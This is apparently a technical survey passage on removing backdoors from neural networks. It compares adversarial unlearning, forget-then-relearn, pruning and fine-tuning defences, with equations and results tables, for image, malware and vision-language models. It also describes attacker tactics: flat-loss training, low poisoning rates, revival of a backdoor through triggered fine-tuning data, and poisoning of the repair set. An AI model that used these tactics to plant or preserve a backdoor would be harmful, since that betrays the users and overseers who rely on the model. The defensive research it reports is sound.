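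Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) alternates two steps. The first alters each clean image so that both models get it wrong and give similar answers. The second updates the repaired model by minimising

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) - \mathbb{1}[\tilde y \ne y]\, \log\big(1 - p_\theta(\tilde y \mid \tilde x)\big)\Big]$$

where x̃ is the altered image, ỹ is the suspect model's answer to it, and p_θ(ỹ | x̃) is the probability that the repaired model gives that same answer. The first term preserves performance on clean images. The second applies only if the suspect model was wrong, and it pushes the repaired model away from the same mistake. Any other answer will do, including a different wrong one.

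Wei and colleagues used 5% of the training data as the clean set. On CIFAR-10, SAU reduced the ASR of a Blended backdoor from 99.9% to 6.1%, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.0%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR of Blended fell from 99.7% to 0.1%, and accuracy from 56.0% to 50.3%. The repaired Tiny ImageNet model classified only 25.3% of the triggered images correctly, about half its accuracy on clean ones. The blended picture may make images harder to recognise, and SAU's objective also allows such errors.

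SAU failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet because the trigger lay outside the range of perturbations that SAU had trained the model to resist. That range was limited to 0.2 per pixel value. The largest change that WaNet's warp made to any pixel value in an image averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU worked, but 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't know whether the limit is high enough.

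Results for the same method can also differ greatly between tests. Wei and colleagues applied I-BAU to Input-Aware backdoors on CIFAR-10 and measured an ASR of 63.4% after the repair. Lin and colleagues measured 27.1% for the same method, attack and dataset, with the same network design and the same starting accuracy and ASR.

### Imitating the trigger more closely

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning*, Zhu and colleagues propose a method called BI-BAU. They start by asking what training data would remove a backdoor completely, meaning that the model would give the same answers as a clean model on both ordinary and triggered inputs.

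To analyse this, they treat training as three tasks learned in sequence: the ordinary task, the backdoor and the unlearning. Let θ₀ be the initial weights, θ_c the weights after the ordinary task and θ_b the weights after the backdoor. Real attacks usually train both tasks together, so the sequence is a simplification. They also use a linear approximation of the network, in which a small change in the weights alters the output for an input x by

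$$f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x) \approx \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x),\; \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} \big\rangle$$

Training on an example x_u moves the weights along the gradient ∇_θ f(x_u). Zhu and colleagues derive two conditions for the unlearning examples:

$$\nabla_\theta f(x_u) \parallel (\theta_b - \theta_c), \qquad \nabla_\theta f(x_u) \perp (\theta_c - \theta_0)$$

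The first requires unlearning to act along the direction in which the weights moved when the model learned the backdoor, so that training with true labels can reverse that movement. The second requires unlearning to act at right angles to the direction in which the model learned its ordinary task, so that the model can still perform that task. TBAR, which subtracts a backdoor from the weights, relies on a similar separation between directions.

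In terms of images, the ideal unlearning example gets the target label from the suspect model and the true label from a clean model. A triggered image does exactly this, while an ordinary adversarial example may fool a clean model as well. The defender has no clean model to check against, so BI-BAU uses the partly repaired model in its place and improves the two together. This follows the pattern of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden data and updating a model:

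1. Copy the suspect model. The copy is the model under repair.
2. Alter each clean image so that the suspect model gets it wrong while the model under repair still tends to get it right. Among such alterations, favour those that shift the image's internal features towards the difference between the two models' final-layer weights, which serves as an estimate of the backdoor direction.
3. Train the model under repair to give the true label for both the clean and the altered images.
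4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the improved model as a better substitute for a clean one.

Step 3 minimises the following loss, where d = θ_b − θ is the distance from the suspect weights:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big) + \frac{\gamma_1}{1 + d^\top F_u\, d} + \gamma_2\, d^\top F_c\, d$$

The matrix F_c measures how strongly the weights affect the model's answers on clean images, and F_u measures the same for altered images. The second-to-last term shrinks as the weights that matter for altered images move away from their old values, so it encourages those changes. The last term discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images.

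Zhu and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, using 5% of the training data as the clean set. The table gives averages over the eight attacks and separate results for SIG, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint pattern of stripes. All figures are percentages. The BI-BAU row is for a defender who doesn't know the target label.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average ASR | Accuracy, SIG | ASR, SIG |
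|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 89.9 | 99.6 | 88.8 | 99.4 |
| Neural Cleanse | 89.2 | 28.1 | 88.1 | 99.6 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.1 | 16.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| I-BAU | 86.8 | 33.8 | 85.8 | 93.6 |
| SAU | 83.8 | 10.0 | 82.6 | 35.2 |
| BI-BAU | 85.6 | 1.4 | 78.3 | 0.5 |

BI-BAU had by far the lowest ASR, but it lost 4.3 points of accuracy on average and 10.5 points against SIG. A second table in the same paper gives an accuracy of 82.3% for the repaired SIG model, so the loss may vary by several points between runs. SAU did much worse against SIG here than in the tests by Wei and colleagues, where its ASR was 1.7%.

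BI-BAU also worked on a vision transformer that Zhu and colleagues built from CLIP's image encoder. Averaged over ten attacks, ASR fell from 85.4% to 5.4% and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.1%. Against the Blended attack, accuracy fell to 73.0%. Zhu and colleagues have not tested the method on language models.

### Why resisting perturbations costs accuracy

An adversarial perturbation often works by disturbing features that help a classifier recognise ordinary images. Training the classifier to ignore the perturbation can make it ignore some of those features too. SAU limits this effect by leaving out perturbations unrelated to the backdoor, and BI-BAU does so by keeping the altered images recognisable.

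Neither can avoid the accuracy loss if the backdoor uses ordinary features. In a clean-label attack such as SIG, the model learns the trigger together with the real features of the target class. The two directions in BI-BAU's conditions are then no longer at right angles, so moving against one disturbs the other. Zhu and colleagues tested this with attacks designed to bring triggered images close to the target class inside the network. BI-BAU still reduced the average ASR to 6.0%, but accuracy dropped by 17.6 points, from about 92% to 75%.

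They also ran an ablation of BI-BAU to see how its additions to adversarial training affect this trade-off. The figures below are averages over four attacks, and the models were 90.3% accurate before repair.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1 | 5.3 |
| With the terms that protect ordinary performance | 87.1 | 10.2 |
| With the terms that target the backdoor | 80.8 | 3.0 |
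| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.2 | 1.6 |

Using the protective terms alone raised accuracy by two points but left more of the backdoor in place, with an ASR of 40.1% for BadNets, for example. Plain adversarial training looks nearly as good as BI-BAU in this table, but its backdoors returned much more easily in the retuning test.

The cost isn't inevitable. I-BAU slightly improved accuracy on GTSRB, where 5,000 extra clean images probably helped more than the perturbations hurt.

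### Forgetting both tasks and relearning one

Forget-then-relearn methods do not search for perturbations. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) note in *Selective Amnesia* that ordinary fine-tuning on clean images can leave a backdoor in place because the model already classifies those images well, so its loss is small and its weights barely change. Giving the same images wrong labels makes the loss large and changes the weights more.

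Their method, SEAM, has two stages:

1. Give each image in a small clean set a random wrong label, and train the model on these labels for one pass. Draw new wrong labels and repeat until accuracy is close to guessing. For ten classes, the researchers stop below 20%.
2. Train the model on a separate clean set with correct labels until it regains 97% of its original accuracy.

In one experiment, copies of a CIFAR-10 model with a 99% attack success rate (ASR) were each trained for one pass on 1,000 clean images, which did not contain the trigger. For the first copy, 100 of the images had wrong labels, for the second 200, and so on. As the number of wrong labels rose, accuracy and ASR both fell to almost zero, with ASR falling slightly faster.

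The model recovers quickly because the forgetting stage mostly changes the layers near the output and leaves the earlier layers, which extract general features, much the same. This also explains why SEAM needs less data than training a new model. On CIFAR-10, a network trained from scratch on 10% of the usual data reached 71.8% accuracy, while SEAM reached 91.4% using the same amount of data for recovery.

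The reason the backdoor should stay forgotten is less obvious. Zhu, Tang and colleagues use the same linear approximation as the BI-BAU analysis, which implies that the recovery stage changes the model's output for an input only as far as its internal representation of that input resembles those of the recovery images. Clean test images have closely matching representations, but triggered images should not, so the model shouldn't recover its old response to them. That difference is an assumption about the attack, since a triggered image still contains most of the original picture.

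SEAM's results fit this argument. With 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for recovery, SEAM reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from almost 100% to below 4% for two attacks on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, across four network designs. Accuracy fell by less than 2.5 percentage points in every case. As the argument implies, SEAM was weaker against Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to make the network represent triggered and clean images similarly, and left an ASR of about 22%.

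The method works with very little data. Zhu, Tang and colleagues also tested it on models from TrojAI, a public competition on backdoors, using clean data equal to about 0.1% of each model's training set for both stages. They report fidelity, which is the repaired model's accuracy minus its ASR, divided by the accuracy before repair. Fidelity averaged roughly 90% in each of five rounds, two with image classifiers and three with language models that labelled text. It doesn't measure whether the repaired model labels triggered inputs correctly.

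The recovery data must be clean, because the model relearns from it. One triggered image among about 5,000 lowered the average fidelity from 98% to 95%, and 50 lowered it to 65%. It also helps if the images are new to the model. In a test on patterns that fooled classifiers without having been planted, recovery with part of the training data left an attack success rate of 43% to 60%, while the same number of unseen images left 29% to 34%. Many defenders would have only public data that the model may already have seen.

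Zhu, Tang and colleagues describe SEAM as suppressing the backdoor without removing every trace of it. They found that an attacker could revive it by adding enough triggered images to make up more than 4% of the data used for later fine-tuning.

### Using forgetting to find the backdoor's neurons

A defender can also make a model forget clean data to look for neurons involved in the backdoor, then return to the original weights. In *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, Min, Pham and Sun (2024) use gradient ascent to increase the model's loss on correctly labelled clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. They then check which neurons in the final layer changed most, because they hypothesize that neurons involved in the backdoor change more than others.

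Their method, ULRL, restores the original model, resets the weights of the suspicious neurons and fine-tunes the model on the clean set. During fine-tuning, a penalty pushes those neurons' new weights away from their old direction, ideally towards the opposite one. A classifier's final layer has one neuron per label, so in a ten-class model the method chooses among only ten neurons, and flagging one amounts to suspecting its label.

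Lin and colleagues tested this idea on neurons throughout the network. They took models with four kinds of backdoor and made each one unlearn clean images and, in a separate run, triggered images with the target label. The neurons that changed most when a model unlearned clean images also tended to change most when it unlearned triggered ones. A defender with no triggered images can therefore use clean images to estimate roughly which neurons would change most in unlearning the triggered ones.

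They suggest this happens because certain neurons in a backdoored model respond very strongly to triggered images. Training the model to forget clean images strengthens those responses further, which overwhelms the signals for ordinary classification. Training it to forget the backdoor weakens the neurons' responses.

TSBD ranks all neurons by the total change in their weights. It then returns to the original model, takes the top 15% of neurons, and zeroes the 70% of weights in that group that changed most. This also harms the model's performance on its ordinary task, so the defender has to fine-tune it on clean data afterwards.

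Ordinary fine-tuning at this point partly restored the backdoor, even though the data contained no triggers. The table shows accuracy and ASR, in percent, for four attacks on CIFAR-10. LF's trigger is a smooth pattern, and SSBA adds a different faint pattern to each image.

| Attack | Before repair | After zeroing | After ordinary fine-tuning | After TSBD's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 / 95.0 | 80.9 / 0.0 | 90.7 / 1.7 | 90.7 / 1.4 |
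| Blended | 93.5 / 99.9 | 82.7 / 0.0 | 91.4 / 6.4 | 91.6 / 2.6 |
| LF | 93.2 / 99.3 | 82.4 / 0.0 | 91.5 / 5.6 | 91.2 / 2.6 |
| SSBA | 92.9 / 97.9 | 83.1 / 0.0 | 91.1 / 7.6 | 91.6 / 1.7 |

The backdoors returned only partially. The BadNets backdoor may not have returned at all, because a clean model's ASR isn't exactly zero either. The 6% to 8% ASR for the other attacks is harder to explain that way. Part of each backdoor probably survived in weights that the zeroing missed, and repairing the model's performance on the ordinary task made it usable again.

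TSBD's own fine-tuning adds a penalty to the usual loss L:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, \lVert \nabla_\theta L(\theta) \rVert_2$$

Lin and colleagues noticed that gradients were larger in backdoored models than in clean ones, so they penalised large gradients during the repair. This kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 3% for all four attacks, and accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

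With 5% of the training data as the clean set, TSBD reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.3% to 2.2%, and average accuracy rose slightly. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell to 1.0% and accuracy fell from 56.2% to 53.8%. RNP, an earlier method that also decides what to prune by making the model forget clean data, reduced the ASR there to almost zero but cut accuracy to 32.2%.

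TSBD was less effective when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training data instead of 5% or 10%. Lin and colleagues think that a weaker attack makes the backdoor's neurons stand out less during unlearning.

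## Fine-tuning on clean data, and on data that is only partly clean

In clean fine-tuning, the defender continues ordinary training on the clean set without looking for a trigger or choosing neurons. Neural networks tend to lose abilities that further training doesn't exercise, so the defender can reasonably hope that the backdoor will fade. This sometimes happens within one epoch, but some backdoors survive a hundred.

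### Why plain fine-tuning stalls

A backdoored model has learned to classify ordinary images and has also learned that the trigger means the target label. No clean image contradicts the second rule, because none contains the trigger. The model also classifies most clean images correctly already, which leaves little for training to correct. For one image with true label y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the model's output is

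$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

where z_k is the model's raw score for label k and p_k is the probability it gives that label. If the model gives the true label a probability of 99%, no entry of this gradient is larger than 0.01, and the weights barely move.

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) took a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor and fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on clean images equal to 5% of the training data. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%, and accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.5%. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons, the gradients were tiny and the size of the weights hardly changed. The neurons that responded most strongly to the trigger had gradients no larger than those of the other neurons.

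Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, describe the same problem in terms of the loss landscape, or how the loss varies as the weights change. They track the ordinary loss on clean images and a "backdoor loss" on triggered images paired with the target label. When the backdoor loss is low, the backdoor works. A good repair would keep the clean loss low and raise the backdoor loss, but plain fine-tuning minimises only the clean loss.

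They fine-tuned models with four kinds of backdoor, using all the available clean images so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. They then measured both losses along the straight line from the suspect weights θ₀ through the fine-tuned weights θ_ft:

$$\theta_t = \theta_0 + t\,(\theta_{ft} - \theta_0), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

Between t = 0 and t = 1, where fine-tuning stopped, the clean loss fell but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the attack success rate dropped, while the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

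A Taylor expansion suggests why distance matters. If the attacker's training ended at a minimum of the backdoor loss, the gradient of that loss is zero there, and for small changes

$$L_{bd}(\theta_t) - L_{bd}(\theta_0) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_0)$$

The matrix H describes how steeply the backdoor loss curves upwards around θ₀. Moving twice as far from θ₀ in the same direction quadruples the rise in loss. However, H may be close to zero in some directions, and the parameters can then move a long way without the model losing the backdoor. An attacker can exploit this by training the model into a flat region of the backdoor loss.

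### Learning rate and number of epochs

Larger learning rates move the weights further. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) makes the most optimistic case for using them. In its tests, a learning rate of 0.0001 left the attack success rate high after 100 epochs, a rate of 0.001 weakened the backdoor gradually over 100 epochs, and a rate of 0.1 removed it within one. The large rate also reduced accuracy, so the paper proposes super-fine-tuning, which uses large rates to disrupt the backdoor and small ones to restore ordinary performance. The learning rate repeatedly climbs from 0.0003 to 0.1 and back, and after about ten epochs the peak drops to 0.001.

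On a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor, the attack success rate was still 97.8% after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to 8.1%, with an accuracy of 93.7%. Sha and colleagues say the remaining 8.1% is in line with the model's predictions on clean images.

The defender in these tests had the entire clean training set. With 20% of it, super-fine-tuning still reduced the ASR of the Blended backdoor to 4.4%, but with 10%, or 5,000 images, the ASR was 95.4% after fine-tuning. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 made the method work with 10% of the data, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.1%.

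Sha and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed a backdoor much more easily when the defender was also adapting the model to a new task. They adapted a backdoored encoder (a network that turns images into features for other classifiers to use) from CIFAR-10 to STL10, another photo collection. When they trained only a new classifier on top of the encoder, the ASR was still 99.8%. Training the whole network for one epoch reduced it to 12.7%. This fits the explanation of why fine-tuning stalls, because a new task produces a high loss and therefore large gradients. The result may also explain why the backdoor partly survived when Gu and colleagues adapted their traffic-sign network to Swedish signs, since they retrained only its last layers.

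Training for longer doesn't reliably make up for small steps. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested text retrievers, which choose documents for an AI system to read when it answers a question. The defender had 27,500 clean training examples, removed 30% of the weights and fine-tuned for 20 epochs. The system then scored 25.5% on questions with the trigger, compared with 25.6% before the repair. Its score on ordinary questions was about 54% both times.

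### Low poisoning rates and the choice of layers

Sha and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data in all their tests. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, varied the poisoning rate from 20% down to 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning worked against BadNets, Blended and SSBA backdoors at rates of 10% or more, but failed at 5% or less. Larger learning rates helped slightly against Blended but reduced accuracy too much.

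They explain this by looking at the features that reach the network's final layer. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images form a group separate from real images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups mix, so a final layer that labels the target class correctly will tend to give triggered images the target label too, whatever its exact weights. Removing the backdoor then requires changing the earlier layers that produce the features.

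To test this, they compared four ways of fine-tuning. The table gives averages, in percent, over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Layers trained | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None (no repair) | 94.7 | 89.9 |
| Final layer only | 94.4 | 90.9 |
| All layers | 92.6 | 74.4 |
| All layers, after resetting the final layer to random weights | 93.6 | 52.6 |
| Earlier layers only, with the final layer reset and frozen | 91.8 | 15.1 |

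Training only the final layer had no useful effect. Freezing a randomly initialized final layer worked best because the earlier layers had to produce new features to suit it. But this method also had the lowest accuracy, and it still left an attack success rate of 65.0% for one clean-label attack at a 1% poisoning rate.

Fine-tuning can still fail when the poisoning rate is high. Zhu and colleagues measured their 82.2% for Blended at a poisoning rate of 10%, where Min and colleagues report that fine-tuning works. Wei, Liu and Zha measured 96.1% at the same rate, also with 5% of the training data as the clean set. The tests used slightly different networks, and Min and colleagues tried several learning rates, so the training settings may explain the conflict. A defender who doesn't know which attack they face can't choose the right settings in advance.

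### Which images to use

The source of the clean images affects both accuracy and how reliably the backdoor is removed. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared images from the model's own training set with several kinds of unseen image. The training images preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor in place, as when plain fine-tuning was used against the Blended attack. Unseen images can produce a higher loss and larger weight changes, which sometimes help remove the backdoor but also make the attack success rate less predictable.

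Accuracy can fall sharply if the images come from a different source than the training data. For a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, fine-tuning on held-out CIFAR-10 images gave 88.7% accuracy and an ASR of 1.9%. Fine-tuning on similar images from ImageNet, shrunk to the same size, gave about the same ASR but only 76.4% accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, one repair with computer-generated images reduced accuracy to 15.4%.

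Wei, Yang and colleagues reduced this loss by adjusting each outside image slightly so that the suspect model classified it more confidently as its true label. This raised accuracy with ImageNet pictures from 76.4% to 85.1%. They limited the size of the adjustment, partly because unrestricted changes that raise the model's confidence in the target label could reproduce the trigger.

### Removing or redirecting neurons

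Researchers have proposed several ways to make fine-tuning change the parts of the model that matter. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced fine-pruning in 2018. It assumes that some neurons serve the backdoor and stay mostly inactive on clean images. The defender measures how active each neuron is on the clean set, removes the least active ones, and fine-tunes the rest:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f_{\theta \odot m}(x),\, y\big)$$

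Pruning uses a mask to set the weights of the removed neurons to zero. Fine-tuning then restores ordinary performance lost in pruning. If the backdoor uses neurons that clean images also activate, pruning misses them, and the method amounts to fine-tuning a smaller network.

Neural attention distillation (NAD), which Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses two copies of the suspect model. The defender first fine-tunes one copy on the clean set to serve as a teacher. The second copy, the student, then learns to classify clean images correctly while matching the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image each layer responds most strongly:

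$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \sum_l \big\lVert A_l^{\text{student}}(x) - A_l^{\text{teacher}}(x) \big\rVert_2\Big]$$

Here A_l is the attention map of layer l, scaled to length 1. The second term can change internal layers even when the student already gives the right labels. But the teacher comes from plain fine-tuning, so if that fine-tuning stalled, the student may copy a teacher that still has the backdoor.

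Zhu and colleagues tested fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD) on ten CIFAR-10 attacks, mostly with a 10% poisoning rate and a clean set of 5%. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95.7% to 21.7% with fine-pruning, 23.7% with NAD and 38.8% with plain fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed at about 92% in all three cases. Results varied widely between attacks. Against the Trojan Attack, for example, NAD left an ASR of 5.8% and fine-pruning left 67.7%.

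### Pushing the weights away from where they started

Zhu and colleagues' own method, FT-SAM, applies sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon \rVert_2 \le \rho} \; L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

where L is the loss on the clean set, ε is a temporary change to the weights, and ρ limits its size. T_θ is a diagonal matrix holding the absolute values of the weights, so large weights can change more than small ones. Each training step has two parts:

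1. Find the temporary change that most increases the clean loss. To a first approximation, this is

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T_\theta^2\,\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert T_\theta\,\nabla L(\theta)\rVert_2}$$

2. Compute the gradient at θ + ε, then apply it to the original weights θ.

The clean loss may be nearly flat at θ, but it is higher at θ + ε, which gives training a larger gradient. The factor T_θ² concentrates the disturbance on large weights. Zhu and colleagues chose this because neurons involved in the backdoor tended to have larger weights than others. In their ten tests, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR from 95.7% to 2.5%, and accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1%.

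FT-SAM did less well at low poisoning rates. Min and colleagues tested a simplified version on CIFAR-10 against 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with all rates at 5% or below, and found an average ASR of 22.1% after fine-tuning. The ASR was 43.0% for BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

Their own method, feature shift tuning (FST), resets the final layer to random weights and then trains the whole network with a penalty for returning to the old ones. If w is the final layer's weights, w₀ its weights in the suspect model, and θ the weights of the earlier layers, the objective is

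$$\min_{\theta,\,w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f_{\theta,w}(x), y\big) + \alpha\,\langle w, w_0\rangle \quad \text{with } \lVert w\rVert_2 = \lVert w_0\rVert_2$$

The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when w and w₀ point the same way, so penalizing it turns the final layer's weights away from their old direction. The earlier layers must then change their features for the model to keep classifying clean images correctly. Fixing the length of w stops training from lowering the penalty just by making the weights very large.

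Min and colleagues report the following average percentages for low poisoning rates, using clean sets of 2% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 5% on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after FST | ASR before | ASR after FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 87.8 | 0.5 |
| GTSRB | 97.4 | 96.2 | 82.1 | 0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.2 | 79.7 | 95.4 | 0.2 |

FST also reduced the ASR of Adaptive-Blend, which deliberately mixes triggered and clean features, from 83.0% to 1.4% on CIFAR-10.

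Wei, Liu and Zha turn their observation about distance directly into an objective. Their method, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), looks for weights as far as possible from the suspect ones that still classify clean images well:

$$\min_\theta \; -\lVert w - w_0\rVert + \lambda \max\big(0,\; L(\theta) - \varepsilon\big)$$

They measure distance only in the final layer, because moving every layer far would make the model overfit the small clean set. They also keep the length of w fixed, since just scaling up the final layer would add distance without changing the model's answers. The penalty applies only when the clean loss exceeds a threshold ε, which they set to 0.1. Below that, training can move the weights further.

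FST and D3 are closer than their descriptions suggest. When w and w₀ have the same length,

$$\lVert w - w_0\rVert_2^2 = 2\lVert w_0\rVert_2^2 - 2\,\langle w, w_0\rangle$$

so increasing the distance is the same as decreasing the inner product. Both methods turn the final layer away from its old direction and rely on the clean loss to make the earlier layers adapt. They differ mainly in how they balance the two aims, and FST always starts from a random final layer.

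Wei, Liu and Zha compared D3 with the other repairs on CIFAR-10, using a 10% poisoning rate and a 5% clean set. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Attack | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0 | 1.5 | 57.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Blended | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| WaNet | 89.7 | 17.1 | 1.1 | 23.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
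| LF | 99.3 | 78.4 | 99.0 | 47.8 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Input-Aware | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

D3 reduced accuracy on the Blended model from 93.5% to 92.3%, about as much as plain fine-tuning did. The figures for the older methods differ sharply from those of Zhu and colleagues, who measured an ASR of 8.3% for fine-pruning against Blended, compared with 99.3% in this table. Both groups used the same type of network, dataset, poisoning rate and size of clean set. Fine-pruning and NAD are therefore hard to rely on, even when one set of tests gives good results.

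D3's results also depend on its settings. Raising λ from 10 to 40 increased average accuracy over three attacks only slightly, from 92.1% to 92.5%, but raised the ASR of Blended from 0.2% to 23.4%. As with BAERASER's penalty, a defender who looked only at accuracy would choose the worse setting.

Wei, Liu and Zha then tested an attacker who anticipates such repairs and trains the backdoored model to end in a flat region of the loss. At the strongest setting, the Blended attack's success rate (ASR) was 82.2% after plain fine-tuning and 91.9% after FT-SAM, but 2.7% after D3. FT-SAM moves the weights only as far as the clean loss drives them, which in a flat region is not far enough to remove the backdoor. D3 pushes the weights away from their starting values even where the loss is flat.

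### Repairs outside image classification

The success of FST doesn't carry over to every kind of model. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) tested repairs on classifiers that separate malware from harmless programs. The trigger is a set of program features that makes malware pass as harmless. The attacker had poisoned between 0.5% and 5% of the training data, and the defender had clean examples equal to 10% of it.

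On EMBER, a collection of Windows programs, plain fine-tuning and FST both left an ASR above 99%. On AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, plain fine-tuning left it at 82% to 100%, while FST reduced it to below 2% at poisoning rates of 2% and 5%. Lower rates were again a problem, even though FST was designed to cope with them. It left an ASR of 81% at a rate of 0.5% and 99% at a rate of 1%.

The attacker built the EMBER trigger from features typical of harmless programs, and it fooled even a model trained without poisoned data up to 90% of the time. Most of the remaining ASR therefore came from a general weakness of malware classifiers, which would persist even if the backdoor were completely removed.

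Nguyen and colleagues' method, PBP, has two stages:

1. Train a new network on the clean set, with an added loss that makes the average and spread of its internal activations match those of the suspect model. The neurons with the largest gradients during this training are the suspects.
2. Add random noise to the original model's weights and fine-tune it. In alternate rounds, add an update that reverses the gradient for the suspect neurons, so that their weights move to increase the loss while the others move to reduce it.

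PBP reduced the attack success rate to between 15% and 18% on EMBER and between 1% and 13% on AndroZoo. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 points on EMBER and 2 points on AndroZoo. Another 20 epochs of plain fine-tuning on AndroZoo recovered part of the lost accuracy without bringing much of the backdoor back.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that plain fine-tuning either left most backdoors working or badly damaged the model's normal performance. On LLaVA, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 83% for five of six attacks. On Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning reduced the ASR of the Blended attack to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions about images fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

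The method in that paper, OrthoPurify, uses fine-tuning only to estimate roughly what a clean model would look like. It trains a copy of the model for eight steps with 64 clean examples, then removes from the original the weight directions that the backdoor appears to have taken over. It edits only the adapter, the part that connects the image and language components. This removed the backdoors in all the tested settings, but it can't restore abilities that the attack destroyed. One attack had reduced Qwen3-VL's captioning score to 25.0, where it remained after the repair.

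### When some of the clean set is poisoned

All these methods assume that the clean set contains no poisoned examples. It may contain some if the defender takes it from the original training data or from the websites where the attacker planted them.

Suppose a defender fine-tunes on 2,500 images and 1% of them are still poisoned. Each epoch then includes 25 images that carry the trigger and the target label. Over ten epochs, the model trains on poisoned images 250 times and on clean images 24,750 times. The poisoned images can still matter despite their small share, because images don't contribute equally to training.

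While the backdoor works, the model gives a poisoned image its target label with high confidence, so the loss is small. If every image has a probability of 99% for its given label, the 25 poisoned images produce 1% of the total loss. Now suppose a repair succeeds and the probability of the target label on the poisoned images drops to 1%:

| | Loss per image | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,475 clean images | −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 | 24.9 |
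| 25 poisoned images | −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61 | 115.1 |

The poisoned images now produce 82% of the loss, and their gradients train the model to relearn the trigger. These gradients get stronger as the repair removes more of the backdoor. If plain fine-tuning had stalled, the poisoned images would make little difference, because the backdoor would survive even without them.

D3 might partly escape this effect. The average loss in the example is 140/2,500, or 0.056. This is below D3's threshold of 0.1, so the penalty that would restore the backdoor would not apply. This conclusion rests only on arithmetic, and with enough contamination the loss would exceed the threshold.

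There is little direct evidence on how well these methods work when the repair data is partly poisoned. There seem to be no measurements of plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM, FST or D3 at stated levels of contamination, and Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect of poisoned repair data to future work. The best figures are for two unlearning methods, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave both methods 1,000 supposedly clean traffic-sign images to repair a model with a BadNets backdoor and an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.4%.

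| Method | Poisoned images among 1,000 | ASR after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 18.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 62.7 |
| I-BAU | 0 | 12.6 |
| I-BAU | 8 | 81.8 |

Eight poisoned images, 0.8% of the data, were enough to undo most of I-BAU's effect. Zeng and colleagues think Neural Cleanse tolerated more because it adds its recovered trigger to more of the images and keeps their true labels, so more examples contradict the backdoor. Plain fine-tuning has no such examples, which suggests it would be at least as vulnerable. SEAM, the forget-then-relearn method, also worked less well when 50 of about 5,000 recovery images carried the trigger.

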